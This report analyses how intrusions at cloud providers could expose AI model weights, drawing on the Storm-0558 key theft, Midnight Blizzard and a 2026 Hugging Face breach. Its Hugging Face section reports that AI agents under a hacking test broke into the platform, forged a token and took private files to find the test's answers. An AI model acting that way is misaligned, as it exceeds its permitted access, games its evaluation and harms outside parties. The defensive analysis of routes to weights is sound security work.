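# Cloud provider compromise as a route to AI model weights

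## Where model weights sit in a cloud and who can reach them

Companies that train the most advanced AI models seldom own all the machines they use. They rent computing power and storage from cloud providers, which own data centres and sell access to them. The largest providers, including Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are called hyperscalers. The model developer is a tenant, one of many customers whose workloads run on the same infrastructure.

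Most copies of such a developer's model therefore sit on hardware that the cloud provider administers, and an intruder who breaks into the provider may reach them without attacking the developer at all. A provider-side attacker is anyone who acts through the provider's own systems or staff: an outsider in its network, a malicious employee, or another tenant who has broken out of its allotted space.

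### What a thief would take

Weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training and that determine its output. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, focuses on them because they embody all the costly parts of a model, namely the computing, the data and the refinements of method. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says that the largest models of mid-2025 had from hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. At two bytes per weight, a common format, a trillion weights take up two terabytes.

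The files that a developer saves during training are larger. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts one such file at about 840 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters. The file holds three four-byte values per parameter: the weight and two running statistics that the training algorithm needs to resume. A thief who only wants to run the model can delete the statistics, which leaves 280 gigabytes, or 140 after rounding each weight to two bytes.

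The size of model weights gives them some protection, and RAND assumes that it makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. How much easier is uncertain. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that data centres serving models often transfer hundreds of gigabytes a day in normal operation, and an attacker with access to many servers could take a small fraction of the weights from each. Size matters even less inside the provider's own network. Microsoft's *OpenAI transforms AI model development with Azure Blob Storage* (2025) gives OpenAI's storage throughput as 10 terabits per second, enough to move two terabytes in under two seconds. An intruder is unlikely to get all of that capacity and would still have to move the copy out of the provider's network eventually, but copying the weights from one storage account to another need not take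 long.

A developer can't cancel stolen weights as it can a stolen password, because no server checks the weights each time they are used. Whoever has the file can run it on their own machines, free of the developer's limits and monitoring. According to RAND, the thief also needs computing power, which it estimated in 2024 would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to work out from the structure of the weights. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

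In Azure, a customer who revokes its encryption key blocks access to everything in the storage account, as Microsoft's *Announcing Storage Service Encryption with customer managed keys GA* explains. Revoking the key does not affect copies that someone took after the data was decrypted.

### From training to serving

During training, the weights sit unencrypted in the memory of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), because the chips need the actual values to do the arithmetic. Hardware fails often, so the training software regularly saves its state, including the weights, in files called checkpoints. Microsoft says OpenAI saves one to Azure Blob Storage, Microsoft's bulk storage service, "every several minutes".

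Slides by Vallery (2024), *Supercharging OpenAI Training*, show the cluster writing each checkpoint to local storage first and then copying it to Blob Storage. At least two copies therefore exist for a time, and the local copy is plaintext unless the developer encrypts the local disks. The number of copies that persist depends on how long the developer keeps them, and OpenAI has reason to keep old checkpoints because it sometimes returns to an earlier point in a run and continues with different settings. Early checkpoints are worth little to a thief, but those from the end of a run are close to the finished model.

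According to Microsoft's *Determine Azure Storage encryption*, Azure's storage service encrypts all data written to it with a 256-bit cipher, which customers cannot turn off, and decrypts the data automatically before retrieval. This protects a checkpoint in Blob Storage from someone who steals a disk, but it does little against someone who can get the storage service to accept a request.

Microsoft manages the encryption keys by default, but customers can manage their own. A customer's key then protects a second key that encrypts the data (envelope encryption). The developer can cut off access by disabling its key, but Microsoft's service still does the encrypting and decrypting. Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for hosting models, works similarly. When a customer chooses its own key for a custom model, Bedrock creates a grant that lets the service use that key, according to AWS's documentation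 on encrypting custom models.

A developer can add its own layer of encryption before the files reach the provider's storage. Microsoft reports that OpenAI does this on top of Azure's encryption, but doesn't say where OpenAI keeps the keys, which determines how well the extra layer protects against a provider-side attacker. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare the options for keeping the keys. The provider's own key management service is the most convenient, but an attacker who compromises either the provider or the developer's administrator account there could decrypt the weights. Running a key service on the developer's own machine, perhaps with a different provider, avoids this risk, but the developer must build and guard the service itself. The developer can also run the key service inside protected hardware next to the model.

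A developer that serves a model from several regions needs the weights in or near each one, which adds more copies. OpenAI has GPU clusters in several Azure regions and copies data directly from storage to storage between them over Microsoft's private network, though Microsoft's description covers data in general, not weights in particular. Azure's own encryption is tied to the storage account, so the service decrypts the data when reading it and encrypts it again at the destination. Encryption that the developer applies itself stays on the file throughout the copy.

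To use the model, a server loads the weights into memory and decrypts them. There is currently no practical alternative, because methods for computing on encrypted numbers are too slow at this scale, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. Cohere, which sells protected model hosting, says in its *Security Model* documentation that without special hardware the infrastructure provider "can read anything in host memory". This hardware, known as confidential computing, keeps memory encrypted or isolated while in use, so that the machine's operator should not be able to read it. It also provides attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the firmware and software it is running. A key service can check this statement before it releases a key. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* notes that protecting the main processor alone would not be enough, because the weights also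 pass through GPU memory.

Unless the model was trained inside such hardware, an unencrypted copy of the finished weights exists outside it just before this stage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise destroying that copy once the encrypted version is in place. If it is kept, it may be easier to steal than the encrypted one.

A developer can serve its model from a cloud in two ways. It can rent machines and run its own serving software on them, which lets it control the operating system and its logs. Or it can hand the model to the cloud provider, which sells access to it. On Bedrock, AWS keeps one "Model Deployment Account" per developer in each region and copies the developer's inference and training software into it after the developer delivers the model, according to AWS's *Data protection*. The Bedrock team owns these accounts, and the developer cannot enter them. The stated benefit is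 that the developer cannot see customers' prompts, but it also cannot see the Bedrock logs, so it must rely on AWS to notice if someone takes the model.

### The layers beneath the developer's software

The developer's code runs on several layers that other people operate. Providers name their teams differently but divide the work roughly as follows, from the lowest layer up.

| Layer | What it does | Who runs it | What an intruder there might gain |
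|---|---|---|---|
| Building and hardware | Houses, powers and connects the servers | The provider's guards, facility staff and technicians | Physical access to disks and boards |
| Firmware and baseboard management controller (BMC) | Firmware starts the hardware; the BMC, a small separate computer on the server board, lets administrators control the server remotely beneath its operating system | The provider's hardware engineers, with code from suppliers | A position that the developer's own monitoring may not see |
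| Host system and hypervisor | The hypervisor divides one physical machine into separate virtual machines | The provider's platform engineers | The memory of every virtual machine on the host, unless confidential computing protects it |
| Identity system | Establishes who is asking and issues access tokens | The provider runs the service; the developer manages its own users and permissions | The ability to pass as a legitimate user |
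| Control plane | Creates, configures and grants access to machines, storage and networks | The provider runs it; the developer's administrators give it orders | Copies of stored data, or new permissions |
| Guest operating system and model software | Trains and serves the model | The developer, on machines it rents | The weights in use |

The identity system and the control plane deserve more attention than they usually get in such diagrams, because they reach many machines at once. The identity system uses a token signing key to sign access tokens, which are digital passes that services accept if the signature is valid. Anyone who steals the key may be able to forge passes for other people's accounts, as the hacking group Storm-0558 did in 2023 with a Microsoft key.

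Cloud provider staff who are barred from logging in to customers' machines can still have power over customers' services through the control plane. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that operators with access to the administrative interfaces can shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a service, including its security policy.

### Four events that look alike

Thefts from a cloud fall into four types, and the difference matters to anyone who has to prevent the next one. News reports tend to call them all cloud breaches.

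An attacker may steal the developer's own credentials. With an administrator's account, the attacker can find the encrypted weights and grant itself permission to use the key that decrypts them. The provider's systems all work as designed during such an attack, so the defence is up to the developer, who can use stronger logins, narrower permissions and a second person's approval for sensitive changes.

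The developer may also give attackers a way in by misconfiguring its cloud account. The best-known case is Capital One, an American bank that stored customer data on AWS. Paige Thompson built a tool that scanned AWS for misconfigured accounts, then used those accounts to download the data of more than 30 organisations, including the bank. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Washington, announced her conviction in *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions* (2022). The intrusion, which came to light in 2019, affected more than 100 million Capital One customers. The bank paid an $80 million fine and settled lawsuits for $190 million.

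Blame for the attack is disputed. In an August 2019 letter quoted in CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*, the security chief of AWS blamed the attack on a firewall that Capital One had misconfigured, and said it was made worse by permissions that were probably broader than the bank intended. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren replied in a letter (Office of Senator Wyden's *Wyden and Warren to FTC*) that Amazon "shares some responsibility" because it had not secured its services against the technique used, which tricks a server into sending requests on an attacker's behalf. The senators have a point about safe defaults. But neither side claimed that Thompson had taken over Amazon's internal systems, and a customer with a correct firewall and tight permissions would have been much safer.

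An intruder who compromises the provider holds one of its system or staff accounts, and may reach customers who made no mistake. Depending on which layer of the cloud the intruder controls, the developer's logs may show nothing, or a request that looks legitimate. The evidence is then in the provider's records, and the developer learns of the theft when the provider finds it and decides to disclose it.

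An attacker can rent an ordinary cloud account and break out of it, through the hypervisor or a shared service, into the provider's infrastructure or another customer's environment. A customer who rents whole servers has no other tenants on the same machines, but still shares storage, network and identity systems with them.

One intrusion can combine several of these. An attacker might enter through the provider and be able to read the weights only because the developer left an unencrypted checkpoint behind. Encrypting or deleting the checkpoint would be worthwhile, but it would not have kept the attacker out.

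### Shared responsibility and what the customer cannot inspect

Cloud providers publish how they divide responsibility for security with their customers. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, from the host operating system and virtualisation layer down to the physical building. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, which includes its data, permissions and choice of encryption. The exact division depends on the service. On a rented virtual machine, the customer patches the guest operating system, while for a storage service such as Amazon S3, AWS also runs the operating system and platform.

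This division of labour makes most customers safer, but it gives them limited means of checking that the provider's controls work. Customers inherit the physical controls in full, and AWS refers them to its control and compliance documentation for evidence that the controls on its side work. A developer can read an auditor's report on the hypervisor but normally cannot examine the hypervisor's code or the firmware beneath it, or see which of the provider's employees used their access last week. Some providers offer more than a general report. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, AWS designed its Nitro servers to prevent operator access entirely, wrote that guarantee into its service terms and had a third party verify it. They add that outsiders find such restrictions hard to check.

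RAND grades the protection of model weights in five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand one of five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"). SL1 should stop amateurs; SL2, professional opportunists; SL3, crime syndicates and insiders; SL4, standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups; and SL5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND collected the security measures from government guidance, security reports, academic literature and interviews with experts. It assigned them to levels partly by using an attack vector inventory, a list of the ways someone could steal weights.

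At RAND's SL1, housing the weights in a cloud provider's data centre counts as the physical security measure. By SL4, RAND does not trust software assurances or general-purpose hardware at the critical points, and compliance documents alone cannot meet the standard. A developer aiming for SL4 has to draw a trust boundary between the people and systems its design relies on and those it must withstand. It is taking the provider's word for any layer it relies on but cannot inspect.

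## Storm-0558 and the stolen Microsoft signing key

The hacking group Storm-0558, which Microsoft has called Antique Typhoon since August 2024, obtained one of Microsoft's token signing keys. In May and June 2023, the group used the key to read email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud mail service, without needing any customer's password. The attack exploited a failure in Microsoft's identity system, which customers relied on but could not inspect.

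The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a US panel of government officials and private-sector experts, interviewed 20 organisations, including Microsoft, Google, AWS and Oracle. It concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Storm-0558 was a Chinese state-affiliated group engaged in espionage.

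### How one key opened so many mailboxes

The identity system issues a signed access token once a user passes its login checks. According to Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023), the service that receives the token checks the signature against a published public key and trusts any token that passes.

The mail server never sees the password and doesn't need to ask the identity system whether it issued the token. *Microsoft hit by Storm season*, by the security company Sophos, presents this as the attraction of the design: it works across different networks without anyone having to share and update a list of genuine tokens, which could itself leak. But if someone steals the signing key, neither changing users' passwords nor two-factor login helps, because a forged token lets the thief in without logging in.

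Microsoft runs one identity system for consumers, called Microsoft account (MSA), and another for organisations, then called Azure Active Directory and now Entra ID. Each has its own signing keys. The stolen key was a consumer key created in 2016, so it should have stopped working by 2023 and should never have worked on an organisation's mailbox.

The stolen 2016 key still worked because Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer signing keys. The consumer system was more than 20 years old, and staff changed its keys infrequently and by hand. Microsoft had automated the process for its enterprise system and meant to do the same for the consumer one. In 2021, after the manual process contributed to a major cloud outage, Microsoft stopped changing the consumer keys. It had planned to retire the 2016 key in March of that year but ran into trouble while hardening the consumer key systems, and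 it had no automatic alert for old keys. Microsoft called the key "inactive" in its July 2023 analysis, but its services still accepted tokens signed with it.

The second failure dates from September 2018, when Microsoft set up a single address from which applications could fetch the public keys of both identity systems. An application using it has to check that a token's signature is valid and that the key belongs to the right system for the account. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains that the company's software library did only the first check. The documentation described the second, but the mail system's developers assumed the library did both. When they switched to the shared address in 2022, enterprise mail began to accept tokens signed with a consumer key.

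A separate design flaw let the intruders obtain new tokens by presenting old ones. The Board found that the intruders could open essentially any Exchange Online account in the world by combining the key with the validation flaw. Microsoft suspects they took the key in 2021. If so, a routine change to the mail software made it far more powerful a year later.

### Six weeks of access

Storm-0558 gained its first known access on 15 May 2023. It may have started earlier, since Microsoft based that date on logs it normally kept for only 30 days. The intruders had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. They also read the mail of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Ambassador to China Nicholas Burns and Congressman Don Bacon. Microsoft eventually counted 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391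 of them in the United States. Victims elsewhere included four government bodies, four educational institutions and three private organisations.

The State Department found the intrusion. On 15 June its security team noticed anomalies in access to the department's mail. The next day the team received alerts from a rule it had written and contacted Microsoft. The rule relied on a log that Microsoft sold only with a premium licence.

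Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or infected devices. On its early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could, which did not help. According to the Board, Microsoft realised on 26 June that the tokens were forgeries that had not come from its identity system, but it had already invalidated the key on 24 June, so one of the dates may be slightly off. After the key was invalidated, Storm-0558 turned to phishing for the same mailboxes, which Microsoft took as a sign that the group had lost its access.

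Microsoft was fairly lucky that the intruders signed enterprise tokens with a consumer key. None of its own systems does this, so Microsoft could attribute every such token to the intruders and use it to trace their requests. If they had stolen an enterprise key instead, investigators would have had to look for tokens that the identity system had no record of issuing, which would have worked only if its records were complete.

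### An explanation that Microsoft had to correct

On 6 September 2023 Microsoft announced the end of its technical investigation and said that a consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory (a crash dump). The software should have removed the signing key from the snapshot, but a timing error left it in. Staff then moved the snapshot from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the corporate network, where Storm-0558 could reach it through an engineer's compromised account. Microsoft no longer had logs that could show the theft, but called this the most probable route.

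Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz praised Microsoft's openness, but Wiz's *Storm-0558 Update* said that Microsoft's September post raised "as many questions as it answers". On 12 March 2024 Microsoft corrected the post, saying that it had not found any crash dump containing the key. It added that the timing error could have affected whether a dump left the secure environment, but not whether the dump contained the key. The post had implied that moving dumps out of that environment was standard practice, but Microsoft now said that it was not, though it had not been prohibited. Microsoft's "leading hypothesis" was still that an operational error let the key leave the secure environment and that the intruders found it in the debugging environment.

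According to the Board, Microsoft realised soon after publishing the September post that it was inaccurate, and told the Board in November. It corrected the post publicly only after the Board had asked about it several times. Microsoft also told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board was right to disagree, because customers who believed the post had reason to think that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw.

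The Board found that Microsoft did not know how or when Storm-0558 had obtained the key. Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption, and was still working through them nine months later. It also had not determined whether the intruders took other keys.

Some evidence suggests that Storm-0558 stole the key in 2021. The group was inside Microsoft's corporate network between April and August of that year, after compromising the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft had bought in 2020. It looked for documents on identity and Azure management. Microsoft knows of no other intrusion by the group into its network, but it has no direct evidence that the group took the key during this one.

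### Missing controls and later repairs

The Board blamed the outcome on a series of avoidable errors and an inadequate security culture. It listed controls that could have helped to prevent, limit or detect the intrusion, and at least one major provider already used each of them. Google had rebuilt much of its identity system after Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies. It has since linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind Aurora. The Board's account of Google, AWS and Oracle comes from briefings by those companies, so it is better evidence of how their systems are designed than of how well they work.

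Microsoft revoked all consumer keys active before the incident and issued new ones from better-protected systems. In November 2023 it announced the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme. TechTarget, citing the programme's first progress report, reported that Microsoft had moved its token signing keys to hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that hold a key and sign with it without releasing it. Later figures come from Microsoft's *Securing our future* (April 2025) and *Secure Future Initiative what's new*, a web page that summarises the November 2025 progress report.

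| Control | Microsoft in 2023, according to the Board | Other providers, according to the Board | What Microsoft has since reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic replacement of keys | Changed consumer keys by hand, then stopped in 2021 | Google does this wherever possible | In place for both identity systems since 2024 |
| Isolated key storage | Protected its consumer keys insufficiently | In use, but the Board names no provider | Keys in HSMs; consumer signing service on confidential virtual machines, as are about 95% of the enterprise signing machines |
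| A record of issued tokens, checked at each use | Accepted tokens it had never issued | Google does this as far as possible | "High coverage for critical tokens", with no percentage |
| Keys with a narrow scope | One key covered all consumers and, through the flaw, enterprises | AWS has separate keys for each user or role; Oracle has a key pair for each customer | Done for "many key types" |
| Credentials tied to one request or session | Anyone holding a token could use it | An AWS signature authorises only one specific action | Not among the seven identity objectives it reports on |
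| One shared library for checking tokens | Used several, which behaved differently | In use, but the Board names no provider | Standard libraries check more than 94% of Entra ID tokens within Microsoft, up from 90% of those for its apps in April 2025 |

The changes to key storage are substantial. An HSM makes the key much harder to copy, and confidential virtual machines should protect the signing service from an administrator of the host machine. An intruder who took over the signing service could still use it to sign false tokens, so the record of issued tokens and the monitoring of the service also matter. The 94% figure offers limited reassurance because the 2023 flaw was in how a single application checked its tokens, and the remaining 6% could include similar flaws.

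The Board points out that a record of issued tokens doesn't work for another company's service that relies on the provider's login. A developer whose internal tools accept Microsoft logins depends on those tools to check each token properly. In July 2023, Microsoft released stronger validation libraries and encouraged customers to install them at their next maintenance window (Microsoft, 2023).

These are Microsoft's own figures, and neither the April 2025 post nor the progress page cites an outside audit. The post credits some of the protections to research by the company's own Red Team, staff who attack its systems to find weaknesses. It also mentions 180 vulnerabilities that outside researchers found in Microsoft's cloud and AI products, but finding bugs across many products doesn't verify how the company handles its signing keys. The Board recommended that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure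 Security Agency (CISA) check every year which of these practices the major providers follow and publish the results, including any refusal to answer. An assessor who cannot obtain such a check should record the repairs as claimed but unverified.

No one can show that the repairs closed the route the intruders took. In April 2025, Microsoft still referred only to the attack methods it "suspects" they used. Assessors can find newer figures in Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026).

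### From mail to model weights

Storm-0558 stole email, and neither the Board nor Microsoft reports any theft of model weights. Microsoft is confident, based on its logs and its tracking of the group, that the intruders used the key only against Exchange Online, but it believes they limited their activity to avoid detection. The Board found that the key could also have given access to other applications, from Microsoft and other companies, that accepted consumer accounts or did not validate tokens properly. The Board does not say whether the key could have given access to Azure's storage or control plane.

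For a forged token to give an intruder a copy of the weights from a storage bucket, several things would have to be true at once:

1. The storage service accepts tokens from the identity system whose key the intruder holds. With a consumer key, this would normally take a validation flaw like the one in Exchange Online. With an enterprise key it would not. Microsoft says that its enterprise keys were unaffected in 2023.
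2. The service doesn't check the token against a record of those issued, and doesn't require proof that the sender is its rightful holder.
3. The identity named in the token has permission to read the weights. A mailbox belongs to its user, so a well-known official's name is enough to choose a target. For weights, the intruder has to find out which employee or automated account has access, or pass as an administrator who can grant it.
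4. The intruder can reach the service over the network. Webmail is open to the internet because people need to read their mail anywhere, while a developer can restrict a storage account to chosen networks.
5. The data is readable when it arrives, as it is if the developer relies on the provider's standard encryption alone.
6. The intruder can move the copy out before someone stops it. Even at a megabyte each, the State Department's 60,000 emails would come to 60 gigabytes, about a thirtieth of a two-terabyte model.

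All of these conditions are plausible, but the third and fourth make weights harder to steal than mail if the developer permits only a few identities and keeps the network closed.

A forged token would not give direct access to weights in a cluster's GPU memory, as it could to weights in a bucket. It could let the intruder send commands to the control plane as one of the developer's administrators, for instance to copy a disk, start a new machine with access to the storage, or loosen a network rule. To reach the memory of a running machine, the intruder would need to take a further step, such as logging in to the machine. If that login relies on the same identity system, a second forged token might be enough.

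Several of the usual defences would fail together against forged tokens. Phishing-resistant logins would not help, because the forger never logs in. Requiring two people to approve any access to the weights is a strong defence against a dishonest employee, but if both approve through the provider's identity system, a forger who can pass as one can probably pass as the other. Even a customer-managed encryption key may not help, because the provider's key service could accept a forged token for an identity that is allowed to decrypt.

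Defences that don't depend on the provider's tokens would still work. If the developer encrypts the weights itself and keeps the key in a service with a separate login, the intruder gets only an encrypted file. Confidential computing can also help if the key service requires attestation regardless of the token presented. Network restrictions work as long as the forged identity cannot change them. Revoking the stolen signing key is still necessary, but it would only prevent further theft. When Microsoft revoked the key, the intruders lost access to the mailboxes but kept the emails they had already downloaded.

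## Midnight Blizzard and later intrusions into companies that host others' data

In late November 2023, five months after Storm-0558 lost its access to Exchange Online, another group guessed a password, got into Microsoft's own office network and read staff email. Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard, and the US and British governments identify it as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. The intrusion put customers at risk because of what they had written to Microsoft.

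### From an old test account to senior managers' mail

The intruders guessed the password to an account that belonged to an old test environment and had no second login factor (Microsoft, 2024). They tried common passwords on a small number of accounts, slowly enough to avoid lockouts, and routed their traffic through home internet connections whose addresses changed too often to block.

From the test account, the intruders found an old test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. They used it to give their own applications a role that allows access to staff mailboxes. An application with that role reads mail under its own identity, so the intruders didn't need the mailbox owners' passwords or second factors.

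Microsoft said that the attack did not result from a vulnerability in its products or services. That is fair, but Microsoft had left the account without a second authentication factor and the application with permissions that a test tool did not need. Its current policies would require a second factor if a team set up the same environment today. Those policies do not protect accounts that predate them, so an assessor should ask how a provider finds such accounts.

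The intruders got into what Microsoft called "a very small percentage" of its corporate mailboxes, including those of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff. They took some emails and attached documents, and seem to have looked first for what Microsoft knew about them. Microsoft had learned of the Storm-0558 intrusion from a customer, but it detected this one itself on 12 January 2024, roughly six weeks after the attack began. It traced the attack through logs of how applications were using the mail service.

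### What the intruders did with the mail

When Microsoft disclosed the intrusion on 19 January, it said it had no evidence that the group had reached customer environments, production systems, source code or AI systems. The same day, it told the US financial regulator that the incident had not had a material impact on its operations, in a filing reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *2024-01-19 MICROSOFT CORP Cybersecurity Incident* (2024).

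By March, the group was using information from the stolen email to gain, or try to gain, further access, and Microsoft reported that the group had got into some of its source code repositories and internal systems. The group had also increased some parts of its attack, such as password guessing, as much as tenfold from January to February. Microsoft still had no evidence that the group had compromised any Microsoft-hosted customer-facing systems.

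Microsoft's January statement may well have been accurate when it was made, but it was a poor basis for deciding that nothing more needed doing. A developer that receives a similar notice should record its date and ask again later. The filing is even less useful to a customer, because it concerns the effect on Microsoft's business. Someone who can read source code may find passwords left in it, or flaws in services that customers use, even though the code itself is not customer data.

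Customers and Microsoft had emailed each other some of the secrets that the group tried to use. These included passwords, certificates and authentication keys, according to an Associated Press report relayed by the security company Tenable. A customer could therefore be in danger even if its own systems and Microsoft's cloud services were working as designed.

### Customers had to work out what they had sent

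The US government treated the stolen correspondence as an emergency. CISA sent a directive to federal civilian agencies on 2 April 2024 and published it nine days later. In CISA's *ED 24-02*, the agency called the theft a "grave and unacceptable risk" and set out what agencies had to do:

- Agencies that knew or suspected that a password, token or key was compromised had to take immediate action on it. By 30 April they also had to reset credentials in the associated applications, deactivate applications they no longer used, and check account logs for misuse.
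- Every agency whose mail the group had taken had to identify the full content of its correspondence with the compromised Microsoft accounts and analyse the impact, also by 30 April.

Microsoft agreed to give agencies metadata for the stolen emails that contained secrets, and to supply it for the rest of the stolen federal correspondence if a federal investigative task force asked. An agency can use the metadata to identify which emails to look for, but it still has to find and read them.

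The main practical difference from a stolen signing key is that Microsoft could not fix the problem alone. It could stop the 2023 forgeries for everyone by revoking one key, but the passwords and keys exposed to Midnight Blizzard belonged to hundreds of separate systems run by other organisations, and each owner had to find and replace its own. However, customers that had never sent Microsoft a secret had much less to fear from Midnight Blizzard, whereas the signing key endangered even customers who had done nothing unusual.

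The directive bound only federal civilian agencies, although CISA (2024) warned that the theft might also have affected other organisations. An affected AI developer would have had to rely on Microsoft, which said it was contacting customers as it found their secrets in the stolen mail. Four months passed between the first intrusion and the directive, and a password that someone had emailed to Microsoft and never changed could have been usable for much of that time.

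### What a developer's correspondence may give away

Microsoft and CISA confirm only that the stolen emails contained credentials, but a developer and a provider that run a training cluster together have much more to discuss. The table lists what their emails could plausibly contain. Only the first row records a known theft, and the rest is inferred from the work involved.

| What the developer may have sent | How it could help a thief | How to reduce the risk |
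|---|---|---|
| Passwords, keys and links that open a storage bucket | They give access until someone changes or cancels them | Share them through a system built for secrets, give them a short life, and replace them when the ticket closes |
| Logs and diagnostic files attached to support tickets | They may contain access tokens, account names and the location of checkpoints | Remove secrets before sending |
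| Memory dumps from failed machines | They may contain encryption keys or part of the weights | Analyse them in the developer's own environment |
| Cluster designs and network diagrams | They show which machines hold the weights and which connections lead there | Send only the part that the engineer needs |
| Requests for capacity | They suggest when a training run will end and where the developer will serve the model | Limit the recipients |
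| Names of administrators and approvers | They tell the thief whom to impersonate | Use shared role addresses where possible |
| Security findings and requests for exceptions | They describe weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet | Keep them out of email and set a date for the repair |

Stolen credentials are the most urgent problem but the easiest to fix, since a developer can replace a key in minutes. A stolen cluster layout may stay useful until the developer rebuilds the cluster or moves to another one.

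The names in a few support tickets could tell an attacker who can forge tokens whose identity to use. Stolen mail and a stolen signing key would therefore be more dangerous together than either alone.

Once a message has reached the provider, the developer has little control over it. An engineer may forward a ticket to a colleague, or an account manager may summarise it for a director whose mailbox an intruder later reads. Deleting the developer's own copy doesn't remove the provider's, and it would make it harder to work out what was exposed after a breach. The federal agencies had four weeks to reconstruct what they had sent. A developer that keeps a searchable archive of its messages and attachments to each provider could probably do this in a day or two, without waiting for the provider's metadata. The archive would need strong protection, because it would hold the same sensitive material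 in one place.

Hardware suppliers hold similar correspondence. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes servers, also disclosed a breach of its cloud-based email, according to iTnews' *Russian threat group crafted malicious OAuth apps to breach Microsoft*.

### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Hugging Face hosts public and private AI models and datasets for other people. The company is much smaller than a hyperscaler, but a developer that stores a private model there depends on it in much the same way.

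Gülen (2024), in *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked*, reported an earlier case of unauthorised access to Hugging Face's Spaces, where users run AI applications. Hugging Face suspected that the intruder had obtained some of the secrets stored with those applications, so it revoked the compromised tokens and notified the affected members.

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking abilities, and the agents were looking for the test's solutions.

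Hugging Face gave the first public account of the intrusion in *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026. The company had found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials that its services used. It had no evidence of tampering with public models, but was still assessing whether the intrusion affected customer data.

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes an intrusion in which agents ran code on 41 of the production machines that process datasets for Hugging Face and gained the equivalent of administrator access to a connected cluster. They downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. They also used Hugging Face's signing material to forge a token, then used it to download a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. Storm-0558 used the same method on a larger scale to obtain email.

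The file related to the hacking test and was not a model. Hugging Face published a fuller account on 27 July, and Schneier (2026) quotes its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The company said that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to the test, and that the only customer records they read were operational metadata about search queries. If that is right, the agents did not reach any customer's model weights, public or private.

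The evidence for this is fairly good, though most of it comes from Hugging Face, the company that was breached. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from logs on an outside machine the agents had used as a base, and compared them with its own platform logs. The IT company noze adds in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* that network records rule out bulk copying from the internal database the agents read. It also notes that no independent forensic investigator had yet confirmed the account.

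The agents took test answers because that was what they wanted. An intruder looking for models, with the same access to the cluster and the same ability to forge tokens, might have been able to take some. That transfer would have been easier to notice, since a large model's weights take up far more than 731 megabytes.

Customers learned of the intrusion from the post of 16 July, three days after the agents' last recorded action. Hugging Face promised to contact affected parties directly and advised everyone to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. OpenAI, also a customer, asked Hugging Face on 17 July whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents might be responsible.

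Customers then waited another 11 days for the list of what the agents had accessed. The general advice to replace tokens was useful in the meantime because it didn't depend on the investigation. Microsoft instead contacted customers as it found their secrets in stolen mail, which spared others unnecessary work but left each affected customer exposed until Microsoft reviewed the relevant email. For a developer protecting model weights, it is worth replacing every credential the provider could have held as soon as the first notice arrives.

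### Modal and the question of other providers

The agents' outside base was on Modal, a company that rents out computing power, and early reports suggested that they had broken into Modal too. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face then updated its account to say they had not. The agents had taken over the container of a Modal customer who had left a service open to the public internet. Modal told OpenAI that neither its platform nor the isolation between its customers had been breached.

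OpenAI (2026) makes the same distinction in its public updates. It calls the Hugging Face intrusion a "platform-level compromise" and separately reports that the agents entered four accounts on four other services, using credentials exposed on the internet. It had seen no evidence of wider effects on those providers. A developer that reads about a breach at its provider should establish early whether the platform itself or individual accounts were compromised.

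Microsoft's posts on Midnight Blizzard and CISA's directive do not report any theft of model weights. Microsoft's closest statement on the subject came in January, when it said it had no evidence of access to AI systems. In March it neither repeated nor withdrew that statement. Midnight Blizzard, Storm-0558 and the Hugging Face case are three confirmed intrusions into companies that host others' data, and none is known to have led to a loss of weights.

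Three cases are too few to show that provider intrusions don't reach weights, and they are not a full list of incidents at hyperscalers and specialist GPU clouds in 2025 and 2026. It is not known whether an intruder reached weights at another provider in those years. A developer can ask each of its providers in writing, and the question should cover the office network and the support system as well as the cloud platform.

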